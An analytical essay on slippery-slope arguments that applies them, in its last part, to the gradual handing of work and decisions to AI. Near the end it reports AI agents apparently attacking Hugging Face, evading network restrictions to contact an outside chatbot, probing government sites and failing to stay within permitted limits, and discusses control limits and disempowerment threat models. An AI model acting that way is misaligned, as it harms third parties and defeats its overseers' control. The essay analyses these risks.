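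In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, Walton (2015) classifies this as a precedent slippery slope. Each ruling would commit judges to similar rulings in similar cases, and vague terms such as "free speech" would leave room to argue about which cases were similar. Such an argument fails if later judges would recognise a difference between the cases and act on it.

Walton tries to fit all these forms into a single scheme, but reports that Lode (1999) saw only a family of related arguments. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objects that Walton's account doesn't distinguish slippery slopes from other arguments about consequences. However these arguments are classified, a claim about consistency needs different evidence from a claim about behaviour.

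The bad end can also be bad in different ways. In his 1985 essay *Which Slopes Are Slippery?*, the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished slopes that lead to a horrible result from slopes that lead to an arbitrary one. Most slippery-slope arguments are about horrible results. The objection to an arbitrary result is that people will have to stop somewhere without a good reason for stopping there, even if nothing at the bottom is especially bad.

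Suppose a school lets a pupil miss an exam for a parent's funeral. Other pupils then ask to miss exams for the funerals of grandparents, godparents, neighbours and pets. Wherever the head teacher stops, the next pupil has a fair complaint, even though none of these exceptions would be disastrous. Brennan's argument was partly of this sort, since he objected that judges could choose which symbols to specially protect only by consulting their own political preferences. An arbitrary line has a drawback, but it is often one worth accepting, as with speed limits.

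### The grey zone

Walton's scheme has six premises:

1. An agent is considering an action $A_0$.
2. $A_0$ would lead to $A_1$, which would lead to $A_2$, and so on to $A_n$.
3. The sequence contains a grey zone, from $A_x$ to $A_y$, and nobody can say exactly where it begins or ends.
4. The agent can stop at any time before some unknown point in the grey zone.
5. After that point, the agent has lost control and has to continue to $A_n$.
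6. $A_n$ is a catastrophe that the agent should avoid if possible.

The conclusion is that the agent should not do $A_0$. In Walton's main example, a father warns his daughter never to try heroin. At first people take it again because they enjoyed it, and they can still stop. As their bodies adjust, they need more of it, and withdrawal becomes so painful that some can't stop even with medical help. People differ in how easily they become addicted, so she can't know in advance how many doses would be too many. Walton uses the term "drivers" for whatever makes the next step harder to resist, which here means the pleasure and the withdrawal symptoms.

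Once the person on the slope loses control, they can't turn back. On Walton's account, the slope is slippery because this point lies somewhere in the grey zone. Someone who thinks "I can stop whenever I like" is right early on and wrong later, but nothing marks the change, so having been in control so far is weak evidence of still being in control.

A slippery-slope argument must show why the agent shouldn't take the first step and stop before the grey zone. Walton replies that people who make such arguments don't claim that the first step alone could make the agent lose control. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the agent should refuse the first step rather than the fifth. The explanation has to come from the drivers. If each dose makes the next more tempting, and the grey zone could begin at the third dose or the thirtieth, someone who plans to stop in time is relying on a resolve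 that every dose weakens. If nothing weakened that resolve, stopping early might be a good plan.

Many slippery-slope arguments describe only the first step and the feared outcome. In 2015 Britain allowed doctors to create babies with genetic material from three people, in order to prevent diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Opponents called this the first step toward designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure doesn't mean automatically approving others. Walton sides with the magazine, because the opponents had not said what the steps in between were or where anyone would lose control. But the reply works only against an argument that leaves these things out. The opponents needed to show only that the first approval made later ones more likely, not that it made them automatic.

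### The probability of reaching the end

Walton's fifth premise, that the agent has to continue, is too strict for most slopes in law and politics, since a parliament can usually repeal what it has passed. Law professor Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) uses a looser definition, which covers any case in which a decision $A$, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about $B$, which you oppose.

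Suppose the route from $A$ to $B$ has $n$ further steps, $S_1$ to $S_n$, and the last of them is $B$. The probability of going all the way is

$$P(S_1 \mid A)\times P(S_2 \mid A, S_1)\times \dots \times P(S_n \mid A, S_1, \dots, S_{n-1})$$

If each of five steps has a probability of 0.9, the probability of reaching the end of the slope is only 0.59. With ten such steps, it falls to 0.35. But if each of the ten steps has a probability of 0.99, the probability of reaching the end is 0.90, about the same as for a single step at 0.9. A critic therefore can't refute a slippery-slope argument merely by counting its steps.

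The probability of each step must be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose a government proposes voluntary identity cards and opponents fear that they will become compulsory. A supporter might put the chance of parliament voting for compulsory cards at 5%, which may be right today. The relevant probability is the chance that parliament would vote for them after most people had carried a card for ten years and banks had come to expect one, which might be 60% (both figures are illustrative).

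The correction can also lower the total. If four steps, each with a probability of 0.9, cause a backlash that cuts the probability of the fifth from 0.9 to 0.2, the probability of all five falls from 0.59 to 0.13. Steps may also share a cause. If all five depend mainly on whether the same party stays in power, then once the first happens, the others are nearly certain, and the probability of all five may be close to 0.9. Because $B$ could also come about by a route nobody has described, the product for one route is only a lower bound on $P(B \mid A)$.

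Even a correct value of $P(B \mid A)$ doesn't show that the first step is a mistake, since $B$ might happen anyway. What counts is how much the first step adds:

$$\Delta = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

If $H$ is the harm that $B$ would do and $G$ is everything gained by taking the first step, there is a case for refusing it when

$$\Delta \times H > G$$

Let $H = 1{,}000$ and $G = 50$, again as illustrative figures. On one slope, the first step raises the probability of the bad end from 0.55 to 0.59. The expected extra harm is 40, which is less than $G$, so the step is worth taking. On another slope, the first step raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12. The expected extra harm is 100, so the step is not worth taking, even though the bad end remains unlikely. Saying only that the first slope "will probably end in disaster" makes it sound like the worse of the two.

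Refusing the first step may also lead to disaster, so $G$ has to include any disasters that the step would help to prevent. This matters most when the bad outcome is enormous. If $H$ is a million, a $\Delta$ of one in a thousand is enough to outweigh a gain of 50, and nobody can reliably estimate such a small difference. The same reasoning would then support an equally speculative warning against refusing.

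### How one decision makes another more likely

Volokh explains why many people doubt that slippery slopes exist. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras on street lamps, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. Voters at either extreme prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme. The moderates can join one side to install the cameras and the other to block face recognition. As long as opinions stay fixed, installing the cameras doesn't make face recognition more likely.

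A slippery slope arises when one decision changes the conditions under which people vote on the next. Volokh describes several ways this can happen and illustrates them with gun registration and gun confiscation.

The first decision may make the second easier to carry out, even if nobody's views change. If the government knows who owns guns, it no longer has to search every home to confiscate them. Registration could also make the remaining searches lawful. American courts would not allow the police to search every house, but a magistrate might issue a warrant to search the home of a registered owner who had failed to hand in a gun.

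Volokh uses the camera example to show how lower costs can turn a minority into a majority. In this version, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras only, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent recordings. In each of the last two groups, 30% think the equipment is too expensive. A proposal needs about 55% of the vote to pass.

| Voters want | Share | Vote for cameras | Vote for the full system at the start | Vote for the full system once cameras are up |
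|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| The full system | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 42% | 60% |

The full system would fail in a direct vote, but the cameras pass, and once the city has paid for them, the full system passes too. The 14% who wanted only cameras have helped bring about the result they like least. But the outcome depends heavily on the numbers. If the middle group were 30% and the last group 50%, the cameras would still pass with 56%, but the full system would get only 50% and fail.

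A decision may also change attitudes, because people tend to assume that existing laws have good reasons behind them. Registration could lead them to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants and may withdraw. Some campaigners count on this effect. Volokh, in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban and wrote that the real justification for banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public" in preparation for confiscation.

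People also let small changes pass. A busy voter may reasonably decide that registration isn't worth a fight, then decide the same about each later restriction until together they amount to something close to confiscation. Courts can drift in a similar way. Volokh points out in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* that legal rules are often vague at the edges, so judges can extend a precedent a little at a time.

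Registration may also shift political power. If it is enough trouble to discourage some people from buying guns, fewer voters will own guns, and gun owners are the people most likely to oppose confiscation. If passing a registration law makes the gun-control movement look strong, its supporters may also find it easier to persuade legislators to go further.

Volokh finds these routes from registration to confiscation fairly plausible only where registration makes confiscation practically or legally easier. He notes that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. A first step can also make the feared end less likely. For instance, registration might help solve enough crimes that fewer voters would want a ban.

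A slippery-slope argument is easier to test when it names a mechanism, because investigators have nothing to check if the claim is only that one thing leads to another. If a register is supposed to lead to confiscation by lowering its cost, they can compare what confiscation would cost with and without a register. They can test the claim that the law changed attitudes by comparing opinion surveys from before and after it.

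### Experiments on category boundaries

Corner and colleagues studied one psychological mechanism in detail. When people put a new item into a category, they may widen the category enough to admit others. If cannabis joins the category of legal drugs, for example, cocaine may begin to look like a candidate too. This should happen more easily when the new item and the later one are similar.

Corner and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether this process could explain why some slippery-slope arguments convince people and others don't. People were more likely to put the beginning and end of a slope in the same category when the two were similar. According to *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025), the main result was that people's acceptance of an argument depended on how probable they thought the steps were and how much the categories of the first action and the final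 outcome overlapped.

Two examples from Corner and colleagues fit this. They think it very likely that voluntary identity cards in Britain would become compulsory, but few people agree that gay marriage will lead to marriage with pets. Voluntary and compulsory cards are the same object under different rules, while a pet is very different from a human spouse.

The experiments give the argument some support. If accepting one case leads people to reclassify similar ones, someone who expects a slide between similar cases is right about how people behave. But the participants were making individual judgements, whereas legislators can write a definition into law, with lawyers and opponents watching for attempts to stretch it. The results therefore don't show how often whole countries slide from one case to the next.

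A persuasive slippery-slope argument does not necessarily identify a real danger. Anderson et al. report that Haigh and colleagues (2016) found that an argument's persuasiveness also depended on who was making it. The speaker's identity may be useful evidence of what the speaker wants, but it doesn't change how likely each step is.

### The Dutch evidence on euthanasia

The Netherlands provides the best-known test of a causal slippery slope. Court decisions had effectively legalised voluntary euthanasia there by 1984. Opponents in other countries predicted that doctors would start ending the lives of patients who had not asked to die, and many later cited Dutch figures as proof that this had happened. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the country's ban on assisted suicide, partly because it saw evidence of a worrying increase in such deaths in the Netherlands. But only one national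 survey, from 1990, had been done by then, and a single survey can't show an increase.

By 2001, Dutch researchers had done three surveys in which they sampled death certificates and asked doctors about the decisions they had made before each death.

| Share of all deaths | 1990 | 1995 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary euthanasia | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Ending of life without an explicit request | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

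Between 1990 and 2001, voluntary euthanasia became about 50% more common, while the rate at which doctors ended patients' lives without an explicit request stayed level. If doctors had gradually been losing their inhibitions, both rates should have risen, so these figures are good evidence against a steady slide over that period.

They are much weaker evidence about the initial effect of legalisation. Lewis points out that nobody measured the rate before 1984, so it may have jumped from 0.2% to 0.8% soon after legalisation, or fallen from 2% (illustrative figures). John Keown, a critic of Dutch practice, argues that a rise is more plausible, because a practice that the law permits within limits is harder to police than one it forbids. Jocelyn Downie infers that there is no slippery slope because the rate has stayed level. Lewis rejects both conclusions because neither has a baseline from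 before legalisation.

The category of deaths without an explicit request is also ambiguous. Critics often cite the roughly 1,000 such deaths in the Netherlands in 1990. In more than half, there was evidence that the patient had discussed euthanasia with the doctor or had once expressed a wish for it. Almost all the patients had only hours or days to live, and in 65% of cases doctors had used only morphine or similar drugs, so some of these deaths look more like the result of pain relief than of euthanasia. The raw figure is therefore a poor measure of how far the country had moved towards the feared outcome, though this doesn't make the other deaths acceptable.

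Comparisons with other countries can partly replace the missing baseline. A European study using data from 2001 and 2002 produced these rates:

| Country | Voluntary euthanasia lawful at the time | Ending of life without an explicit request, share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium (Flanders) | No | 1.50% |
| Denmark | No | 0.67% |
| Netherlands | Yes | 0.60% |
| Switzerland | No | 0.42% |
| Sweden | No | 0.23% |
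| Italy | No | 0.06% |

If legalisation had a large effect everywhere, the Netherlands should stand out, and it doesn't. Some supporters of legalisation go further and argue that prohibition leads to more deaths without a request, because doctors breaking the law avoid discussing it with patients. They cite Flanders and an Australian survey that found a rate of 3.5%. But Italy, Sweden and Britain had bans and low rates, and the Australian survey's method probably inflated its figure.

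Countries may also have had different rates all along, for reasons such as the quality of palliative care or how much doctors usually tell their patients. Where euthanasia is a crime, doctors may lie about it, even in anonymous surveys.

Lewis thinks the best evidence would be a marked change within a short period around legalisation, and suggests that Belgium, where a survey predates the law, might provide it. Even such a change would need careful interpretation. An earlier Flemish survey found a rate of 3.2% in 1998, so the rate seems to have halved by 2001 without any change in the law. If Belgium had legalised euthanasia in 1999, supporters could have credited the law with the fall.

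Attitudes can also change while a rate stays level. In the 1990s, Dutch courts decided two cases in which doctors had ended the lives of newborn babies, and some critics regard the acceptance of such cases as the real slide. Critics who make this separate claim must also show that legalisation caused the change in attitudes. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule suggest that attitudes may have changed first and led to legalisation.

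Lewis finds no evidence that legalisation increased the rate of non-voluntary euthanasia in the Netherlands, but concludes that the data can't rule out an increase. The slippery-slope argument still fails in the form opponents of legalisation gave it, because they claimed that the slide had been observed. A more modest opponent could say that an increase remains possible and would be a grave harm, but would have to compare that risk with the risks of a ban. Lewis cites a study of illegal euthanasia by Roger Magnusson, who found botched attempts and even strangulations, disproportionately in countries where legal help was hard to get.

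### What has to be established

Some philosophers would prefer people to give up slippery-slope arguments altogether. *Living on a Slippery Slope* accepts that some are cogent but calls it prudent to avoid them in moral and political debate, because people mostly use them to defend the status quo by making others fear change. David Enoch makes a cleverer objection in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001). These arguments assume that people are bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, they will also be bad at distinguishing good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, and anyone who starts with a good one will end up using bad ones, so nobody should start using them.

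Corner and Hahn (2007), in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*, reply that Enoch's argument doesn't succeed. It certainly has to meet the same standard as any other slippery-slope argument. Enoch would need to show that using a good argument makes people much more likely to accept bad ones, and that this does more harm than ignoring real slopes would. People may also get better at telling the two apart if they know what to look for. Someone who opposes a first step because of where it leads should be able to establish the following:

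- The first step and the bad end are definite enough for people to tell whether each has happened.
- A named mechanism connects each step to the next. If the claim is only about consistency, the reasons for the first step must also justify the last.
- Each step is likely enough, given the steps before it, for the whole chain to matter.
- The bad end is more likely after the first step than without it.
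- The added risk outweighs what people would lose by refusing, including any dangers that refusal brings.
- If the argument claims that people will lose control, something specific would prevent them from going back.
- No stopping point lies on the way at which people both could and would halt.

Critics usually attack the last of these. *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes the legal scholar Rick Hills, who says that there are plenty of "conceptual ledges", or natural resting places, for anyone who looks for them. Walton similarly recommends looking for a bright line through the grey zone, and thinks courts are often good at finding one. A principled ledge fully answers the logical form of the argument but only partly answers the causal form, because people who can stop at a line may still choose to cross it.

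Volokh quotes the common reassurance that if we can stop now, we will be able to stop in the future. He points out that the two "we"s may be different people. In the camera example, the voters who wanted only cameras had a clear line between recording a street and recognising the faces in it. They lost because 60% of the voters preferred to allow face recognition as well.

An official's assurance that a measure will go no further may also be unreliable. In 1993 Sandra Starr, of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said that a measure to keep minors away from cigarette machines was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Volokh pairs her statement with a later report that the commission had banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The first measure may not have caused the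 second, and many people would welcome both, but Starr's assurance didn't bind the commission.

A stopping point therefore reduces the risk only as far as people are likely to respect it. Suppose, for illustration, that a slope would otherwise lead to the bad outcome with a probability of 0.59. A stopping point that people have an 80% chance of respecting reduces this to 0.12, while one they have a 10% chance of respecting reduces it only to 0.53. Both might be equally clear, and the difference would come from who has the power to move the stopping point later, what they would gain by moving it, and whether an earlier commitment could stop them.

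## The slippery-slope argument about handing work and decisions to AI

A company that lets an AI model draft its letters this year may let it choose suppliers next year and decide whom to hire the year after. The company could stop at any of these steps, so anyone who predicts that it won't has to explain why. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers an explanation that covers whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no sudden takeover. It requires only that companies, governments and individuals keep making the choice that benefits them at the time, even if no AI system plots against people.

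Kulveit and colleagues set out their case in six claims. Rearranged as a slippery-slope argument, it has five premises:

1. Handing a piece of work or a decision to AI benefits whoever hands it over.
2. Each handover makes the next one cheaper and makes it more expensive to go back.
3. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's labour and consent.
4. Under competition, nobody who stops can stay stopped.
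5. The process ends in a lasting loss of human influence.

The third premise is the least familiar, and the others matter much less without it. If institutions would serve people just as well after they stopped needing them, people could hand over their work to AI and lose little.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on human work is a more important influence. Because institutions need workers, they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, even when nobody is trying to steer them. This influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

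In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. A café serves people because they have money, and most of them earn that money by working. If AI did the work, wages would no longer be people's main source of money, and businesses would look for customers elsewhere. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI may eventually do the complex ones too. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can handle, and no minimum wage applies to them.

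Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same. If machines also did its policing, it would not need officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and it might detect a protest early enough to prevent it. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what existing ones meant.

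Culture depends on people to spread ideas. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on material could weaken this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and newspapers wrote about it, so the personality entered the data that developers used to train later models. Some models from other companies now adopt it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

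Governments, markets and public opinion often keep one another in check, but their influence on one another can also do harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing its staff with AI could likewise spend some of that money lobbying against any law that would prevent it from doing so.

### How bad the end would be

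People might become richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer reliably get food or housing, because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Either could count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, because people would have lost the power to choose a better future.

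A society could prosper and still be at risk of either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers in this model would have good reason to welcome automation in the early years, while their wages were rising.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more abrupt end. According to her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-related disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates this with a thought experiment, not a forecast, set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40%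 of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country can survive any shock of up to 100 units. Disruptions reduce this capacity by 5 units a year, and repairs restore 2. After 20 years its capacity is down to 40, and a shock of 50, which it would have survived at the start, destroys it. If repairs restored 5 units a year, its capacity would stay at 100 however long the disruptions continued. The hypothesis therefore depends on damage outpacing repair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but does not estimate the rate of damage or repair, or say where the critical threshold lies.

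Accumulative risk is only partly a slippery slope, because some of its harms, such as criminals getting into the power grid, are not things anyone decides to allow. But it could make stopping harder, because a country already struggling with fraud, blackouts and unemployment has less money and trust left for the difficult job of taking decisions back from AI.

### Who gains from handing work over

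The fastest handover of work to AI on record is inside an AI company, Anthropic. It reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work.

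The figures support the first premise, because Anthropic's staff would probably not have handed over so much work if doing so had slowed them down. But Anthropic produced both figures, sells the model they describe, and used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. The code figure is also a poor measure of influence, because an engineer who decides what a program should do, then accepts or rejects what Claude writes, still makes most of the decisions. The research figure is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because whoever leads a piece of research decides what to try next.

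Most businesses have moved much more slowly. In July 2026, 22% of US firms reported using AI in a Census survey, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). The figure overstates how many decisions firms have handed to AI, since a firm that only uses a chatbot to polish its emails counts as a user. But it could understate the share of people who work at firms using AI, because it counts a corner shop the same as a bank with 100,000 employees.

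Handing work to AI is probably profitable for some kinds of work and not yet for others. If it were always profitable, 78% of firms would be making an expensive mistake by not doing it. The argument's first premise is well supported for software and AI research, but for the rest of the economy it is a prediction about what better models will do.

### Whether people can take the work back

Anthropic's figures can't show whether one handover makes the next easier, because Claude also improved during those months. Staff might have given each new model more work even if they had never used the old one.

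Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, show with a simple model how earlier handovers could matter. An organisation sends work to whichever worker, human or machine, has the higher score

$$U = \frac{q}{c} + \eta m$$

where $q$ is the quality of the work, $c$ is its cost, and $m$ is how well the rest of the organisation fits around that worker. This fit improves as the worker takes on more of the tasks, and $\eta$ is how much it counts.

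Suppose staff offer a value for money $q/c$ of 1, whoever already has the work gets a bonus of 0.5 for fit, and whoever has the higher score gets all the work. These figures are illustrative, and the rule is simpler than Shu and Wei's. The staff start with a score of 1.5, so the AI wins the work only when its own value for money rises above 1.5. The AI then gets the bonus, so it keeps the work unless its value for money falls below 0.5, even though the staff would be the better choice whenever that value was below 1 if the organisation could start afresh.

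With a bonus of only 0.05, the AI would get the work at 1.05 and lose it again at 0.95, so going back would be easy. The second premise depends on how large the bonus is, which Shu and Wei don't measure. It may be large where a handover destroys skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that AI will soon do, and companies to stop paying for the training, so after some years there may be nobody to hand the work back to. The bonus also protects human workers at first, which may be one reason so many firms haven't adopted AI.

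A company could find out how much it depends on AI by working without it for a month and recording the cost. Unless companies run such tests, the claim that handing work and decisions to AI is hard to reverse is plausible but mostly conjecture.

### Aligned AI, owners and voters

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. Many people would expect solving alignment to prevent this, because an aligned system would warn its user when a handover was against their interests, and could bargain and lobby for them. But an aligned system that works for a tobacco company helps to sell tobacco. Two rival firms might each get honest advice that replacing their staff will harm the public in the long run, and both might go ahead because the one that held back would lose its customers.

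This reply works where the trouble comes from competition. It is weaker where people would lose influence because they didn't notice it happening or couldn't organise a response. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and keep up with the pace of AI-run institutions, so they accept that aligned AI could help. But aligned AI would have to help ordinary people about as much as it helped the companies and officials they deal with, and alignment alone doesn't guarantee that.

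Another objection is that people would still own the companies, the land and the computers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who can't follow what their AI systems are doing may also control them only in name. But the example of the aristocracy supports a fairly mild conclusion, because they lost influence to other people and most of them did not end up hungry. The objection's larger weakness is that many people own very little, so even if owners kept all their power, most of humanity could lose its own.

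Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters taxed AI companies and shared out the proceeds, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would live on government payments, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

That answer may put too much weight on taxes. Retired people contribute little labour, yet democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Rentier states show what can happen when a government has an independent income, but strong institutions can apparently withstand it. No country has yet tested whether elections would still protect people if the government needed neither their taxes nor their service as police officers and soldiers. The third premise is well supported as an account of why states became responsive to their citizens, but it is much less certain that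 states would stop responding to citizens they no longer needed.

### Whether the pauses of 2026 were stopping points

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* and reporting by Axios.

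In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering all other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits.

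These decisions disprove the strictest reading of the fourth premise, that competition makes halting impossible. OpenAI stopped valuable work while its rivals carried on. But it restarted the August training run within weeks, and by 19 November it had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The halts therefore only delayed the company's overall progress, though GPT-6.1 Astra itself may never be released.

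A delay can still change the outcome. OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and if those safeguards work, the later models may be safer than the earlier ones would have been. It matters whether the company would have kept training paused if it had found no solution, but the pauses don't show this because it has not publicly been in that position. They also concerned models that had misbehaved, and none of them removed AI from work that customers had already given it.

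Anthropic's plans are better evidence for the fourth premise. The company had to describe its business to investors in a filing called an S-1 before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. Companies tend to stress every possible danger in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. Even so, Anthropic asks for a slower pace while telling its investors that it would lose out if it slowed down alone.

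Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to work mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs a company, the more the company can gain by getting around it. Countries face the same temptation, and if cautious ones fall behind, the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

Shu and Wei place more hope in fixed limits. They would never let AI make decisions that are very hard to reverse or directly control critical resources such as weapons and computing centres, and they would let it expand its own powers only with outside approval. They prove that people keep control in their model as long as all these limits hold, but this follows almost immediately from how they define control. Keeping the limits in place is the difficult part, and they acknowledge that organisations are always under pressure to cut the cost and delay of human review.

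### Organised resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts for describing only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks real societies would notice what was happening and respond, and that conflict over AI could slow its spread, reverse it or divide countries that take different paths. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before anyone has built it.

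Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, including strikes, boycotts and protests, but mainly to explain why it would stop working. Their explanation fits the later stages of a handover better than the early ones. A state can't ignore a strike while it still depends on human workers, so people have the most power if they resist early. Jedlička is right that an account of the whole process should include this. He doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, though, and opposition that makes headlines may still be too weak to change what companies do.

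### The dispute over "handoverism"

A public argument in November 2026 about handing power to AI was an early example of such opposition. On 25 November, the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report, including the company's denial. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's next article, mentions a slide from several years earlier that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

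Critics call this view "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Axios's summary of their objection, that giving AI such power would put people on a "slippery slope to forfeiting free will". As stated, this is a weak slippery-slope argument because it includes neither the intermediate steps nor anything that leads people from one to the next. Mowshowitz points out that AI already makes some decisions, such as whenever it writes code for him.

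Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He calls handing government over to AI "a terrible idea". He writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argues that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument applies word for word to government by AI.

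Amodei separates this from letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program. He calls his view of such automation "mixed". It could save many lives, but he would consider limiting AI that builds its own successors, and slowing or stopping some uses to give workers time to adapt. He wants society as a whole to decide some of these cases, and governments, AI companies and individual consumers to decide others. He also says rival executives repeat slogans about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's.

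The post convincingly answers the charge that Amodei wants AI to rule, but not the argument that gradual disempowerment could lead to AI rule without anyone wanting it. Governing consists largely of tasks. A government might let AI draft a bill, then assess tax returns, then decide where to send the police. Each step would automate a specific task, and together they would cover much of what a state does. The distinction between automating tasks and handing over government is therefore clear at the extremes but vague in between, which is where a slippery slope would occur. Leaving the decisions to many separate people and organisations also means that nobody has to decide how much to hand over in total.

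The other executives who took part reject a handover just as firmly. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in a post that nobody should accept a "handover" of society (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). But he finds it hard to imagine how people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He believes a good outcome is possible, though probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default path". In a later post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg had urged all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to AI that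 improves itself.

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, called handing over control a "silent consensus" and said it was an extremely common view among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them like it. This view could be a prediction or a wish, since someone who expects AI to end up in charge may be dismayed by it. The Axios report did little to distinguish the two.

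Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no plan. In his view, apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative to a handover that he has seen either involves something worse or would soon fail. He thinks a recent proposal by Boaz Barak confirms this. Barak would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep people in charge, but Mowshowitz says that this requires limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to do that.

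Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, and nobody has voted on that. Anthropic once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles Claude should follow, but the company decided what to do with their answers.

The dispute partly supports Jedlička. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, rival companies worried in private that talk of ceding control would increase political opposition, so public opinion already had some effect on what executives said. If Amodei is right that the companies' products hardly differ, public opinion has had much less effect on what they sell.

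### What one company's refusal would change

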